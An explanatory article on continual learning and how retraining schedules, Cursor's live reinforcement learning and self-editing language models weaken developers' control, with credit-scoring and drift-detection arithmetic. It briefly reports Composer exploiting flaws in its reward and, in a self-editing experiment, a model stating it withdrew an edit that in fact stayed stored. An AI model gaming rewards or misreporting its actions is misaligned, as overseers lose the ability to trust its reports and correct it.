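# Continual learning from changing data and developers' control over what systems learn

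## Software built on fixed data and systems that keep learning

Continual learning is the practice of updating a machine learning model over time on newly arriving data, without retraining it from scratch. IBM's *What is continual learning?* describes the traditional procedure, in which developers decide what a model is for, assemble a fixed dataset, run the model through it many times, test the result and put it to use. Software built this way keeps behaving as it did when it was tested, whereas a system that keeps learning may change, and its developer no longer picks every example that shapes it. Companies use such systems for spam filtering, fraud detection and price setting, where patterns can shift quickly. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are mostly built on fixed data, although the memory features of these products can make it seem that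 the models keep learning.

### One credit-scoring program in three forms

A lender wants a program that accepts or refuses loan applications. In the simplest form, an employee writes rules that refuse anyone who missed more than two payments last year or whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income, and accept everyone else. (The figures are illustrative.) These rules determine every decision, so a tester can read them, work out what the program will do with any applicant, and run it to confirm. The test results still hold a year later if nobody has edited the rules, but they don't show whether 40 per cent is still a sensible limit.

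The lender can instead let past loans set the rule. It collects 50,000 of them, each with the applicant's details and a record of whether the borrower repaid. This collection is the training set, meaning the examples from which software computes the model's weights. Weights are the numbers inside a model that store what it has learned. A very small model might have three of them, here −3, 0.8 and 2:

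z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (debts ÷ income)

estimated risk of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The upper line adds up the warning signs, and the lower one turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the model's estimates with what the borrowers actually did, moves each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. This process produces the 0.8, which nobody types in. Large language models get their weights by the same kind of adjustment, but they have billions of them, too many for anyone to work out a lending policy by reading them.

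An applicant with two missed payments and debts equal to half her income gets z = −0.4, an estimated risk of 40 per cent. If the lender's cut-off is 30 per cent, the program rejects her application. The lender now stops training, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at one moment) and uses that copy to assess applications. This copy is a frozen model, meaning its weights do not change while it is in use, so the same application scores 40 per cent in January and in December. Before launch, the lender also measures the model's accuracy on 10,000 loans kept out of the training set. That accuracy can change even though the model does not, because it depends on who is applying. If a recession or a new branch brings in people unlike those in the test, the original figure is no longer a reliable estimate of the model's accuracy.

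Finally, suppose the lender refits the model every month on newly closed loans, each time starting from the current weights. A long strike at a local employer leads many reliable borrowers to skip payments and catch up later, and the weight on missed payments drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The same applicant now gets z = −1.0, or 27 per cent, and the program accepts her. Nobody decided that missed payments should count for less. The program's behaviour now depends on its starting weights, the update procedure and who happened to borrow in the meantime. January's test still correctly describes January's checkpoint, but it is evidence about June's model only to the extent that somebody has checked that the two behave alike. If two banks buy the program in January and each refits it on its own customers, by December they are running different programs, neither of which the vendor tested.

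### Changes to the weights, and changes around them

It is harder to tell whether a language model has learned anything, because much besides its weights can change its answers. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) distinguishes a training phase, which encodes information in the weights, from a later phase in which the finished model handles new inputs. Training begins with pre-training on large collections of text, followed by post-training, which shapes how the model behaves. Post-training can make a large difference. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes an experiment in which human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, to those of the much larger GPT-3.

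After training, the developer, the user or the surrounding software can still change what the model produces, most simply through the prompt. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the text in that window affects the reply. Adding five worked examples before a question often improves the answer, though it is less clear why. Researchers who tested GPT-3 this way left open whether the examples taught it an unfamiliar task or helped it recognise one it had seen in training. In either case, the weights don't change, and the effect ends with the session.

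Retrieval automates this. Software searches a collection of documents, or the web, and places the passages it finds in the context window. If the lender runs an assistant that looks up the current lending policy before answering staff questions, replacing the policy document changes the answers at once.

Saved memory works similarly, using notes about the user. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Claude stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it as it would a web link or an attached file, which can make it appear to remember someone. The forum essay *When Memories Get Good* likens these notes to the summaries a model writes when its context window fills up. In both cases, one instance of the model leaves compressed text for a later one to read.

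In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write a system's output as a draw from the distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, which can include earlier messages, memories and weights. (This z is unrelated to the score in the credit example.) In a fully frozen system, z keeps its value from the day of release. The same question may still produce different wordings because the output is partly random, but the probabilities are the same for every user on every day. A conversation changes z until the session ends, and a saved memory changes it for longer, but neither changes the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues count all of these changes as continual learning. The following sections keep to the narrower usage, which reserves the term for changes to the weights.

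There is a practical reason for the narrow usage. An operator can undo a change in a document store by deleting the document. Removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering the model's parameters selectively, which nobody knows how to do reliably, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). *RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling deployed language models, recommends on similar grounds that developers not make every kind of adaptation by changing the weights.

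A system appears able to learn a fair amount without changes to its model's weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) pairs a frozen model with an external memory and feeds it signals that a workplace already produces: whether the customer accepted the solution, whether an employee had to edit the draft, and whether the product passed its compliance checks. After a failure, the memory can also receive the verified solution. The contents of the memory can be moved to a different model. Part of the motive is to avoid the new round of evaluation and safety work that every weight update requires.

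A model with frozen weights can still behave inconsistently. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that within a single conversation, accuracy already falls as the context grows long, and safety refusals can weaken over many turns. *RADE* cites attacks that extract the contents of an agent's memory, and treats a memory without rules about what it keeps as a hazard in itself. A tester who reports that "the model" has not changed therefore needs to specify what that term includes. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise notes that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean the weights and sometimes the whole workflow around them, and the claim can be true of one but not the other.

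Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used technique, falls between the two. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares this to sticking notes into a cookbook, and says it suits small updates better than large changes of skill. The added weights are hard to interpret, like other learned weights. But the developer still has the original model, so the update is easier to undo than if the whole model had been retrained.

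### What developer control means

From here on, developer control means the ability to choose what a system learns from, see what it learned, test those changes before use, and reverse them.

Someone who writes the credit rules by hand has all of these abilities almost in full. With the frozen model, the lender chooses the 50,000 loans, tests a model that doesn't change, and can go back to an earlier checkpoint if the new one performs poorly. Seeing what the model learned is easy with three weights and very hard with billions, so the developer of a large frozen model has already lost much of that ability.

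Monthly refitting weakens the lender's other forms of control. The lender still decides which loans qualify as training examples, but borrowers supply those examples, and some will surprise it. It also has to test the model regularly instead of once. There are now two ways to undo what the model has learned. Restoring January's checkpoint takes minutes but discards everything the model has learned since, useful or not. Removing only what it learned from the strike is much harder.

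A developer can have one of these abilities without the others. It might be able to restore an old version without knowing what went wrong with the new one, or know which data did the damage but have no clean way to remove it. Wilf-Townsend is also concerned that if using a model changed it, some control over its behaviour would pass from laboratories, which have the staff and expertise to run tests, to users, who mostly do not.

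A model can be fully controlled in this sense and still perform badly. After the strike, the frozen credit model may be perfectly controlled but wrong about half the town, while the refitted one gets those borrowers right. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a similar example of a coding assistant trained in January that does not know March's software libraries and repeats a mistake its user has corrected a hundred times. Developers have good reasons to want models that learn after release, but they have less control over such models.

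### Do general-purpose models learn in use?

Most large language models have been frozen between releases, though people often assume that a chatbot retrains itself on each conversation. Telling a frozen model that it did well does not change its weights, as Transformer notes, and neither does correcting it. A company can still collect feedback from conversations, train a new version on it, evaluate that version and release it, so a chat from spring can influence the model released the following autumn. Someone at the company has to decide on each of those steps.

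Users who feel that a chatbot has changed overnight can still be right, because one product name can refer to different sets of weights over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines blind comparisons between models on the public site Chatbot Arena. Of its 129 models, 73 had openly published, fixed weights. Others were dated snapshots, which vendors keep unchanged. The rest were aliases, names that a vendor can point at a different model at any time, and the study excluded them from its comparisons between frozen models.

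In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said much the same in January 2026, and the evidence published up to late November 2026 gives no reason to revise that. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint of 16 November by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, still describes the normal language model as trained once, frozen and deployed. Where companies advertise learning about the user, the feature tends to be memory. Meta's Muse Wonder models, released in October, have an "Active Memory" that keeps important information about a user across conversations and retrieves it when relevant, according to Anews' *Meta launches new AI models to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from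 18 November, describes research, internal use and public release as separate stages, with a safety review before each advance. This is consistent with updating models release by release, but it does not prove that the weights stay fixed after release. Some doubt remains because companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

Research has moved further than the products. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training data and update instructions. Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, runs a small memory module that changes its own weights when something unexpected arrives, next to a main model that stays frozen. Fan, Liu and their co-authors used no training. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a programming workspace and graded answers to practice mathematics problems,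 and let it edit itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports the details. Under the procedure that required a check before submission, eight sessions produced three edits and five withdrawals. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, and the weakest gained half a point, which could have been luck. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody is known to have replicated the work, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

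Opinions differ on whether products will need continual learning. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to it, but with about five weeks of the year left, no company had announced a general-purpose model that confirmed his prediction. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the case for doing without it: if a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model with a large enough context window could keep those six months of experience as text. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, consider it a mistake to reduce the subject to managing context and preventing forgetting, since what matters is whether a model becomes more competent as the world changes. If products did rely on long context, developers could still test the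 weights as a fixed object, and their difficulties would shift to the text that accumulates in the context.

Specialised products come closest to learning in use. The coding company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, according to Wilf-Townsend. Engram, a company founded in 2025, trains existing models on a customer's own information and, in research with the legal AI company Harvey, has combined information stored in the model's weights with structured notes and document search, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. The start-up Trajectory lets a customer connect an openly available model to the applications its staff use, then automatically retrains the model on the resulting feedback. Inc. Russia lists Harvey and Nvidia among Trajectory's clients. Even these models do not change with every exchange. As of mid-2026, Trajectory was updating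 its models once a week and hoped to do so once a day, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*.

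## Choosing whether, when and where a system learns after release

Developers decide how soon a product should learn from its users. Trajectory makes updates weekly, and Cursor makes several a day. A developer can also leave a released model unchanged, retrain it on a fixed schedule, or wait to retrain it until there is a sign that something has changed. Developers also have to decide whether the learning takes place in one model that everyone shares or in a separate copy for each customer.

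### Keeping the model frozen

The lender can leave January's credit model as it is. Testers can then take as long as they like, and they can reproduce a fault found in June because it was already in the model in January. *Lecture 6* of a course for engineers (Tobin, Le and Rachakonda, 2022) treats every retraining as a risk, because the new data may be corrupt, may come from an attacker, or may no longer represent all the cases the model has to handle. A frozen model avoids that risk, and all four parts of control stay as strong as they were at release.

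The faster the world changes, the more accuracy a frozen model loses. Models can tolerate some change. Tobin and colleagues show a simple classifier that performs equally well after one group of data points has moved a long way. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, treats freezing as a basic defect and proposes machines that keep learning while in use. According to The Indian Express' summary of the argument, *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, people now do all of that work before release: they collect the data, design the training and rebuild the model when it fails in new conditions. Under the proposal, a component named System M would take over much of this work, controlling which data the system attends to and whether it learns by watching or by acting. Developers would then lose much of their control over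 the choice of data, which is the part they control most firmly when a model is frozen.

A developer can also freeze the model and adjust only the rule that turns its output into a decision. If defaults rise, the lender can lower its cut-off from 30 to 25 per cent without changing the weights. Tobin and colleagues call this online adaptation and say that teams fairly often do it with algorithms that try several settings and favour the ones that work. The system then learns only a single number, which anyone can read, test and put back. But a new cut-off cannot fix the strike problem, because it treats two applicants with the same score alike, even if only one missed payments because of the strike.

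### Retraining on a schedule

The simplest way to keep a model current is to retrain it at fixed intervals. Tobin and colleagues recommend starting with a version in which a team logs all its data, labels a random sample, trains once a week on the last month's examples, tests the result and checks some predictions by hand. *When to Retrain* (2026) finds that production systems commonly default to a schedule, partly because teams lack evidence about when a more sophisticated policy is worth the effort. Nearly every machine learning engineer asks how often to retrain, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 9. Continual Learning and Test in Production*.

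The answer depends on what retraining costs, what mistakes cost and how the model will perform in future, as *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) sets out. A simplified calculation shows how these trade off. Suppose each retraining costs the lender K dollars, and the daily loss from using an ageing model starts at zero and grows by c dollars with each day since the last update. If the lender retrains every T days, its average daily cost is

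K ÷ T + c × T ÷ 2

which is lowest when T = √(2K ÷ c). With K at $2,000 and c at $10, the best interval is 20 days, at an average cost of $200 a day. Retraining weekly would cost about $321 a day and retraining every 60 days about $333. (The figures are illustrative, and real losses seldom grow in a straight line.)

The calculation so far leaves out the chance that the new model is worse. If one retraining in fifty goes wrong and costs $100,000, the expected cost of each retraining rises by $2,000 and the best interval lengthens to 28 days. Cheaper training shortens the interval. Tobin and colleagues cite the delivery company Grubhub, which cut its training costs by a factor of 45 by training its existing model further on new data alone. If the lender's whole cost per retraining fell that far, the best interval would drop from 20 days to three. Cheap computing therefore favours frequent updates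 unless the calculation also includes the cost of testing them and of releasing a bad one.

Updating a system on a schedule weakens the developer's control only moderately. The developer still selects the data, and reviewers can plan their work because they know when the next version is due. Each cycle also leaves one checkpoint that the developer can go back to. Testing suffers most, because each release makes part of the earlier evidence out of date, and a fixed deadline can lead the developer to release a version before reviewers have finished.

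### Retraining when an alarm fires

A team can instead retrain when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as when accuracy falls below 90 per cent. This approach responds faster to unexpected changes and avoids retraining a model that still works. But it needs good measurements, which the lender may not have because it learns only months later whether a borrower has repaid. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) criticises both fixed schedules and fixed thresholds because a setting that suits one period can trigger too many or too few updates in another. It proposes software that repeatedly chooses between retraining and waiting, based on current signals and expected cost. In its tests, a cautious version did better than the usual rules of thumb, including a schedule that retrained equally often.

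A team can detect a problem quickly and still take a long time to fix it. *When to Retrain* gives the example of a fraud model whose error rate climbs five per cent in an afternoon. The old model keeps classifying transactions it no longer handles well until a replacement is ready. If review takes a week, an alarm within the hour helps little, which puts pressure on the team to shorten the review.

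The developer also loses some choice over when the system learns and what it learns from. Tobin and colleagues list a bug in the software that prepares the data and an outside shock such as Covid among the causes of sudden change. Both could set off the same alarm, but retraining after the bug would train the model on faulty data. An attacker who could trigger the alarm might also choose when the model retrains. The developer's control therefore depends heavily on whether the alarm alerts a person or starts the training automatically. Tobin and colleagues think manual retraining is good enough in many cases and suggest automating it when a team retrains more than about once a month.

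### Cursor's Tab model

Updating several times a day from live use is rarer, and the best-documented case is Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing Tab. Jain and two colleagues at Cursor (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. All the performance figures for Tab and for Cursor's larger model, Composer, come from the company itself.

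Cursor chose to change the Tab model itself so that it would produce fewer suggestions that users reject, rather than add a filter to hide them. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had such a filter, a small separate model that used 11 features of the situation to score each suggestion and hid any that scored below 15 per cent. A filter like this leaves the main model unchanged, and a person can inspect its 11 weights.

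It did this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards for what it does. The particular technique, the policy gradient, lets the model vary its behaviour at random, records which actions earned high or low rewards, and shifts the weights so that the well-rewarded ones become more likely. In symbols:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, and a for the model's action, which may be to suggest nothing. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes that action, and R is the reward. The left-hand side is the direction in which to move the weights to raise the average reward J. On the right, ∇ log π is the direction in which to move them to make a given action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes actions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. E is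 the average over many situations and actions.

Jain illustrates the reward with simple numbers: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 0.4 the expected reward is 0.15, so the suggestion is worth showing. At p = 0.1 it is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. Cursor sets a threshold of 25 per cent through its choice of reward, but does not specify how the model should estimate p. The model learns that from training on examples supplied by users. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

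The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and traffic stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Almost all of the gain would then come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, which makes the editor less distracting but doesn't improve the code it suggests.

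Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, so 12 to 16 cycles fit in a day. At the stated traffic, an average cycle covers 25 to 33 million requests. People can read only a tiny fraction of those requests before the model learns from them.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer takes on larger jobs than Tab. It edits files, runs commands and answers the programmer's follow-up messages. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce the computer quite well but not the person directing the work. Training on real sessions removes that mismatch.

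Cursor begins each cycle by collecting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from sessions with the current checkpoint. Software converts users' reactions into rewards, and the training system uses them to update all the weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including its CursorBench benchmark, to look for serious losses of ability. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts collecting again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

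Cursor also reports A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time, for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small, and Cursor gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error. But the measurements come from people doing their own work, which a benchmark can only imitate. Users' reactions are still an imperfect measure of quality, and monitoring has shown Composer exploiting flaws in its reward.

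Live updating has not replaced ordinary releases. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 came out in May with 25 times as much synthetic training data, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Both versions start from Kimi K2.5, a model with weights published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor can select the data for its own training, but it had no say in the data used to train Kimi K2.5.

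### Why the training method forces frequent releases

Cursor's pace is partly a result of using the policy gradient, which averages over actions that the current weights would produce. After an update, the recorded suggestions still come from the old weights, so Cursor has to release the new model to users to get matching, or "on-policy", data. Jackson and colleagues add that their reward is noisy even with fresh data, and that stale data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

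The method therefore shortens the time for review, because collection, training, testing and release all have to fit into Composer's five-hour cycle. If a reviewer spent two days on each checkpoint, the cycle would take more than two days. Cursor could keep training in the meantime, but only on data from a model that it had already changed. Developers also have less choice over what the system learns, because selection has to be automatic at this volume of data. Having a previous checkpoint that is only hours old may help Cursor reverse a recent change, but a user who complains about something that happened last week is describing a version that Cursor has since replaced dozens of times.

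Researchers disagree about how fresh the data need to be. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates made from each batch of collected answers rose from 4 to 16. *BAPO* (2025) found that with older data, training was less stable and the model's outputs lost variety faster. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that old data still held useful information, but a run that used it more freely improved at first and collapsed midway.

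Other results support slower release. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) presents a method meant to stay stable when the model collecting the data lags well behind the model being trained. Accuracy with the method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stayed between 46.3 and 46.7 per cent as the number of updates per round of data collection rose from 8 to 128.

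*On-Policy Residual Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes collecting fresh data as a design choice, because a developer can in principle reweight old data instead. If the old model showed a kind of suggestion 80 per cent of the time and the new one would show it 40 per cent of the time, each recorded reaction to it counts half. This correction works badly when the models differ a lot. If the old model made a suggestion 1 per cent of the time and the new one would make it 50 per cent of the time, each reaction counts fifty times, even if it was a careless keystroke. If the old model never made the suggestion, there is no reaction to reweight.

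Much of this research uses problems whose answers software can check, and its results may not apply to training on the reactions of programmers at work. If they do, a company could collect eight batches from one checkpoint, make eight updates and release once, giving its reviewers about eight times as long to examine each release. Cursor would then be choosing its short cycle for simpler or better training, and a customer or regulator could reasonably ask for a longer one.

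### One shared model or a copy for each customer

Tab and Composer pool what they learn across customers. A problem that one customer meets once a year may turn up daily across all of them, which gives a shared model more examples to learn from, and the developer has only one set of weights to test. But a mistaken lesson also reaches every customer at once, and pooling averages over real differences. If the strike affects only one of the two towns that the lender serves, a shared weight on missed payments will settle somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, too harsh for the town with the strike and too lenient for the other.

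Developers can give each town or customer a separate copy of a system, which can then adapt to local conditions. A bad update harms only one customer, and the data need not leave that customer's premises. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and Jackson and colleagues see live training as well suited to this because the examples come from the people the model will serve. However, Composer's reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions, and a small firm may not produce enough of them for frequent updates.

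Testing becomes much harder when each customer has a separate copy that keeps learning. A thousand customers with weekly updates produce 52,000 checkpoints a year, and each copy has fewer examples to test it on. When a tester measures accuracy a on n examples, the typical chance error is √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n). For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, this is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 3 points with 100. A fall from 90 to 87 per cent would therefore be clear in a shared model tested on 10,000 examples, but could easily be chance in a copy tested on 100. The developer can run one large standard test on every copy, but that test will not cover the local habits each copy is meant to learn.

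The developer may also see less of the data. When privacy or device limits rule out logging everything, Tobin and colleagues suggest that the device send back either statistical summaries or a sample of the raw data. A summary can show that the inputs have changed, but it lacks the examples needed to explain an odd answer. A sample includes some of those examples but may miss the rare ones.

Resetting one copy is simple, but repairing a fault in the original model takes more work because the developer has to apply the repair to every copy, and the repair may have different effects in each. Separate copies also complicate liability, since the vendor supplied the starting weights and the customer's data changed them.

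Low-rank adaptation is a compromise in which customers share one frozen model and each has its own added weights. The developer can test the shared model once but still has to test it with each customer's weights, because users interact with the combination.

### A model that edits its own weights

In all these arrangements, people write the procedure that computes each update, but the November 2026 preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* describes a model that works out the changes itself. Fan, Liu and their co-authors used Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and blocked the usual training tools. The work is experimental, and no product is known to use it.

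A session in the main experiment starts with the model's answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics and a report on how those answers failed. In an earlier session of the same kind, 80 per cent of the answers hit the length limit, while 96 per cent of those that finished were correct. The model can then run code that reads or changes its weights, compare its answers with and without an edit, or examine its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. It has three hours, 20 test runs and 200 runs of code. The researchers' software then checks the edit on 256 problems that the model could not use during the session, and the model submits or withdraws it.

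In three of the five sessions that ended in withdrawal, the model had produced no edit that it chose to keep, and in the other two it withdrew its edit after the check. The three submitted edits raised accuracy on new problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The best one added 0.5 to one kind of setting in 48 of the model's layers. It also cut the share of answers that ran out of space from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent, so much of the gain probably came from finishing more often rather than from better mathematics. With the edit, the model got 439 answers right that it had otherwise got wrong, but it also lost 182 that it had otherwise got right, though some of the changes in both directions will be due to chance.

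The check before submission predicted the size of the final gain poorly. The weakest and best submitted edits both scored 2.5 points above the unedited model on the check, but they gained 0.5 and 6.6 points on the final test. This may be because the check allowed much shorter answers than the final test.

The failures are as relevant to control as the gains. A version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. One with 4 billion kept adding edits after its own tests showed that they broke it, and withdrew them only at the end. In an early session, the largest model wrote that it was withdrawing its edit, but the researchers' software did not run the code in its final message, so the edit stayed in the stored weights. The researchers counted the session as a withdrawal. An operator who relied on the model's statement would have been wrong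 about which weights were stored.

In a separate test, the researchers made a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The undamaged model, reading only the copy's weights, found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. The model had also changed 19 undamaged matrices, and without those changes the repaired copy would have reached 55.0 per cent.

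In a similar case two weeks earlier, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, according to The Rio Times. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments of the same kind by humans, Hindustan Times reports in *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

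Self-editing weakens the developer's control unevenly. The researchers chose the practice problems, but the model chose what to change. Each edit is a short piece of code, so a person can read and undo it more easily than an ordinary training update, although seeing that a setting rose by 0.5 does not show how else the model's behavior will change. Testing is the weakest part of this control, because the experiments measured whether answers were correct and complete but did not test safety. Fan, Liu and their co-authors call for human approval after an evaluation of both safety and task performance. At three hours per session, one machine running continuously could require up to eight such approvals a day.

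## Detecting that the data have changed

Teams need to measure whether the data have changed, either to trigger retraining or, if they keep the model frozen, to know when to stop relying on the original test. The lender can compare this month's applicants with the 50,000 borrowers in the training set, which is quick but can miss changes that cause errors. It can also count the model's mistakes, but only after borrowers have had time to repay.

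### Three kinds of change

Let x stand for the details of a case and y for the correct answer, which for the lender is whether the borrower defaults. P(x, y) is the probability of meeting a given combination of the two, and it splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(y | x) is the probability of default for an applicant with those details.

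In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The lender opens a branch near a university and gets younger applicants, but applicants with the same details are as likely to default as before. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Flu is more common in January than in July, but it causes the same symptoms in both months. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so an old rule becomes wrong. During the strike, two missed payments became a weaker sign of default.

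These kinds overlap. Suppose 90 per cent of people with flu cough, and 20 per cent of people without it do. If 2 per cent of a doctor's patients have flu, a patient who coughs has an 8 per cent chance of having it. If 20 per cent have flu, the chance is 53 per cent. The label shift has also changed P(y | x), although anyone who knows the new flu rate can calculate by how much. The strike changed P(x) too, because more applicants had missed payments.

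Researchers use the terms for drift differently. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) apply "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y). They call a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y | x) real drift. A monitor can detect virtual drift without labels (the correct answers), but it usually needs them to detect real drift.

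Changes also differ in timing. A sudden change takes effect between one case and the next, as when a law bans a type of loan. In a gradual change, a growing share of cases follows the new pattern while the rest still follow the old one. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also covers recurring change, such as Christmas spending. A lender that retrains on December's data alone may have a worse model in January, so it might do better to train on a full year of data.

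### Comparing new inputs with the training data

Banks commonly use the population stability index. The lender sorts its training cases into bands, for example by credit score, and records the share q in each band. It then works out the share p of current applicants in each band and adds up

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so gains and losses can't cancel out. Suppose the training shares were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the current shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the index is

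(−0.1 × ln 0.8) + 0 + (0.1 × ln 1.5) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063

If they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it is

(−0.2 × ln 0.6) + 0 + (0.2 × ln 2) = 0.102 + 0.139 = 0.241

The index has to compare new data with the training set. If one borrower in a hundred moved from the top band to the bottom one each month, the shares would go from the training figures to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in 20 months. An index comparing each month with the previous one would stay below 0.001 throughout.

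By the usual rule, an index below 0.10 calls for no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may justify rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to an example published in 1994 by Lewis, who also named the index. Lewis did not tie them to the number of cases or to a defined size of change. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) objects that banks apply them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss changes. *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, from the statistics software company Minitab, treats 0.2 as a severe difference. The lender's 0.24 is therefore severe by Minitab's rule but only worth investigating by the usual one.

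The number of cases strongly affects how the index should be read. When nothing has changed, chance alone gives an average index of roughly (number of bands − 1) ÷ (number of cases), which is 0.18 for 50 borrowers in ten bands. In simulations of this situation by Potgieter and colleagues, the index was high enough 24 per cent of the time that a bank following the rule would have rebuilt a good model. For 10,000 borrowers the average is 0.0009, so an index of 0.05 would be clear evidence of a change, but a bank following the rule would take no action.

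Potgieter and colleagues propose instead calculating the cut-offs from the number of bands, the number of cases and the shift tolerated in each band. But their recommended tolerance shrinks as the number of cases grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal bands, a lender using their settings would rebuild the model once each band of 500 had gained or lost about 31 borrowers. The stability index for that shift is about 0.004, too small to prompt action under the old rule. Neither method measures whether the model's estimates have become worse.

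A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version, the lender takes a feature such as income and finds, for each value, the share of training cases and the share of current cases at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The lender then pools all the cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the largest gap again. This is repeated thousands of times, and the p-value is the fraction of random splits that give a gap at least as large as the original one. By convention, a p-value below 5 per cent counts as evidence of a change.

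With enough data, such a test detects changes too small to matter. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) consider a bank whose customers go from 50 to 50.5 per cent male, measured on 100,000 people. They get a p-value of 0.15 per cent if they treat the original share as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples raises it to about 2.5 per cent, which is still low enough to count as a change. They suggest measures that don't depend on sample size, including the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. The overlap is 90 and 80 per cent in the lender's two examples, figures a manager can understand without knowing statistics.

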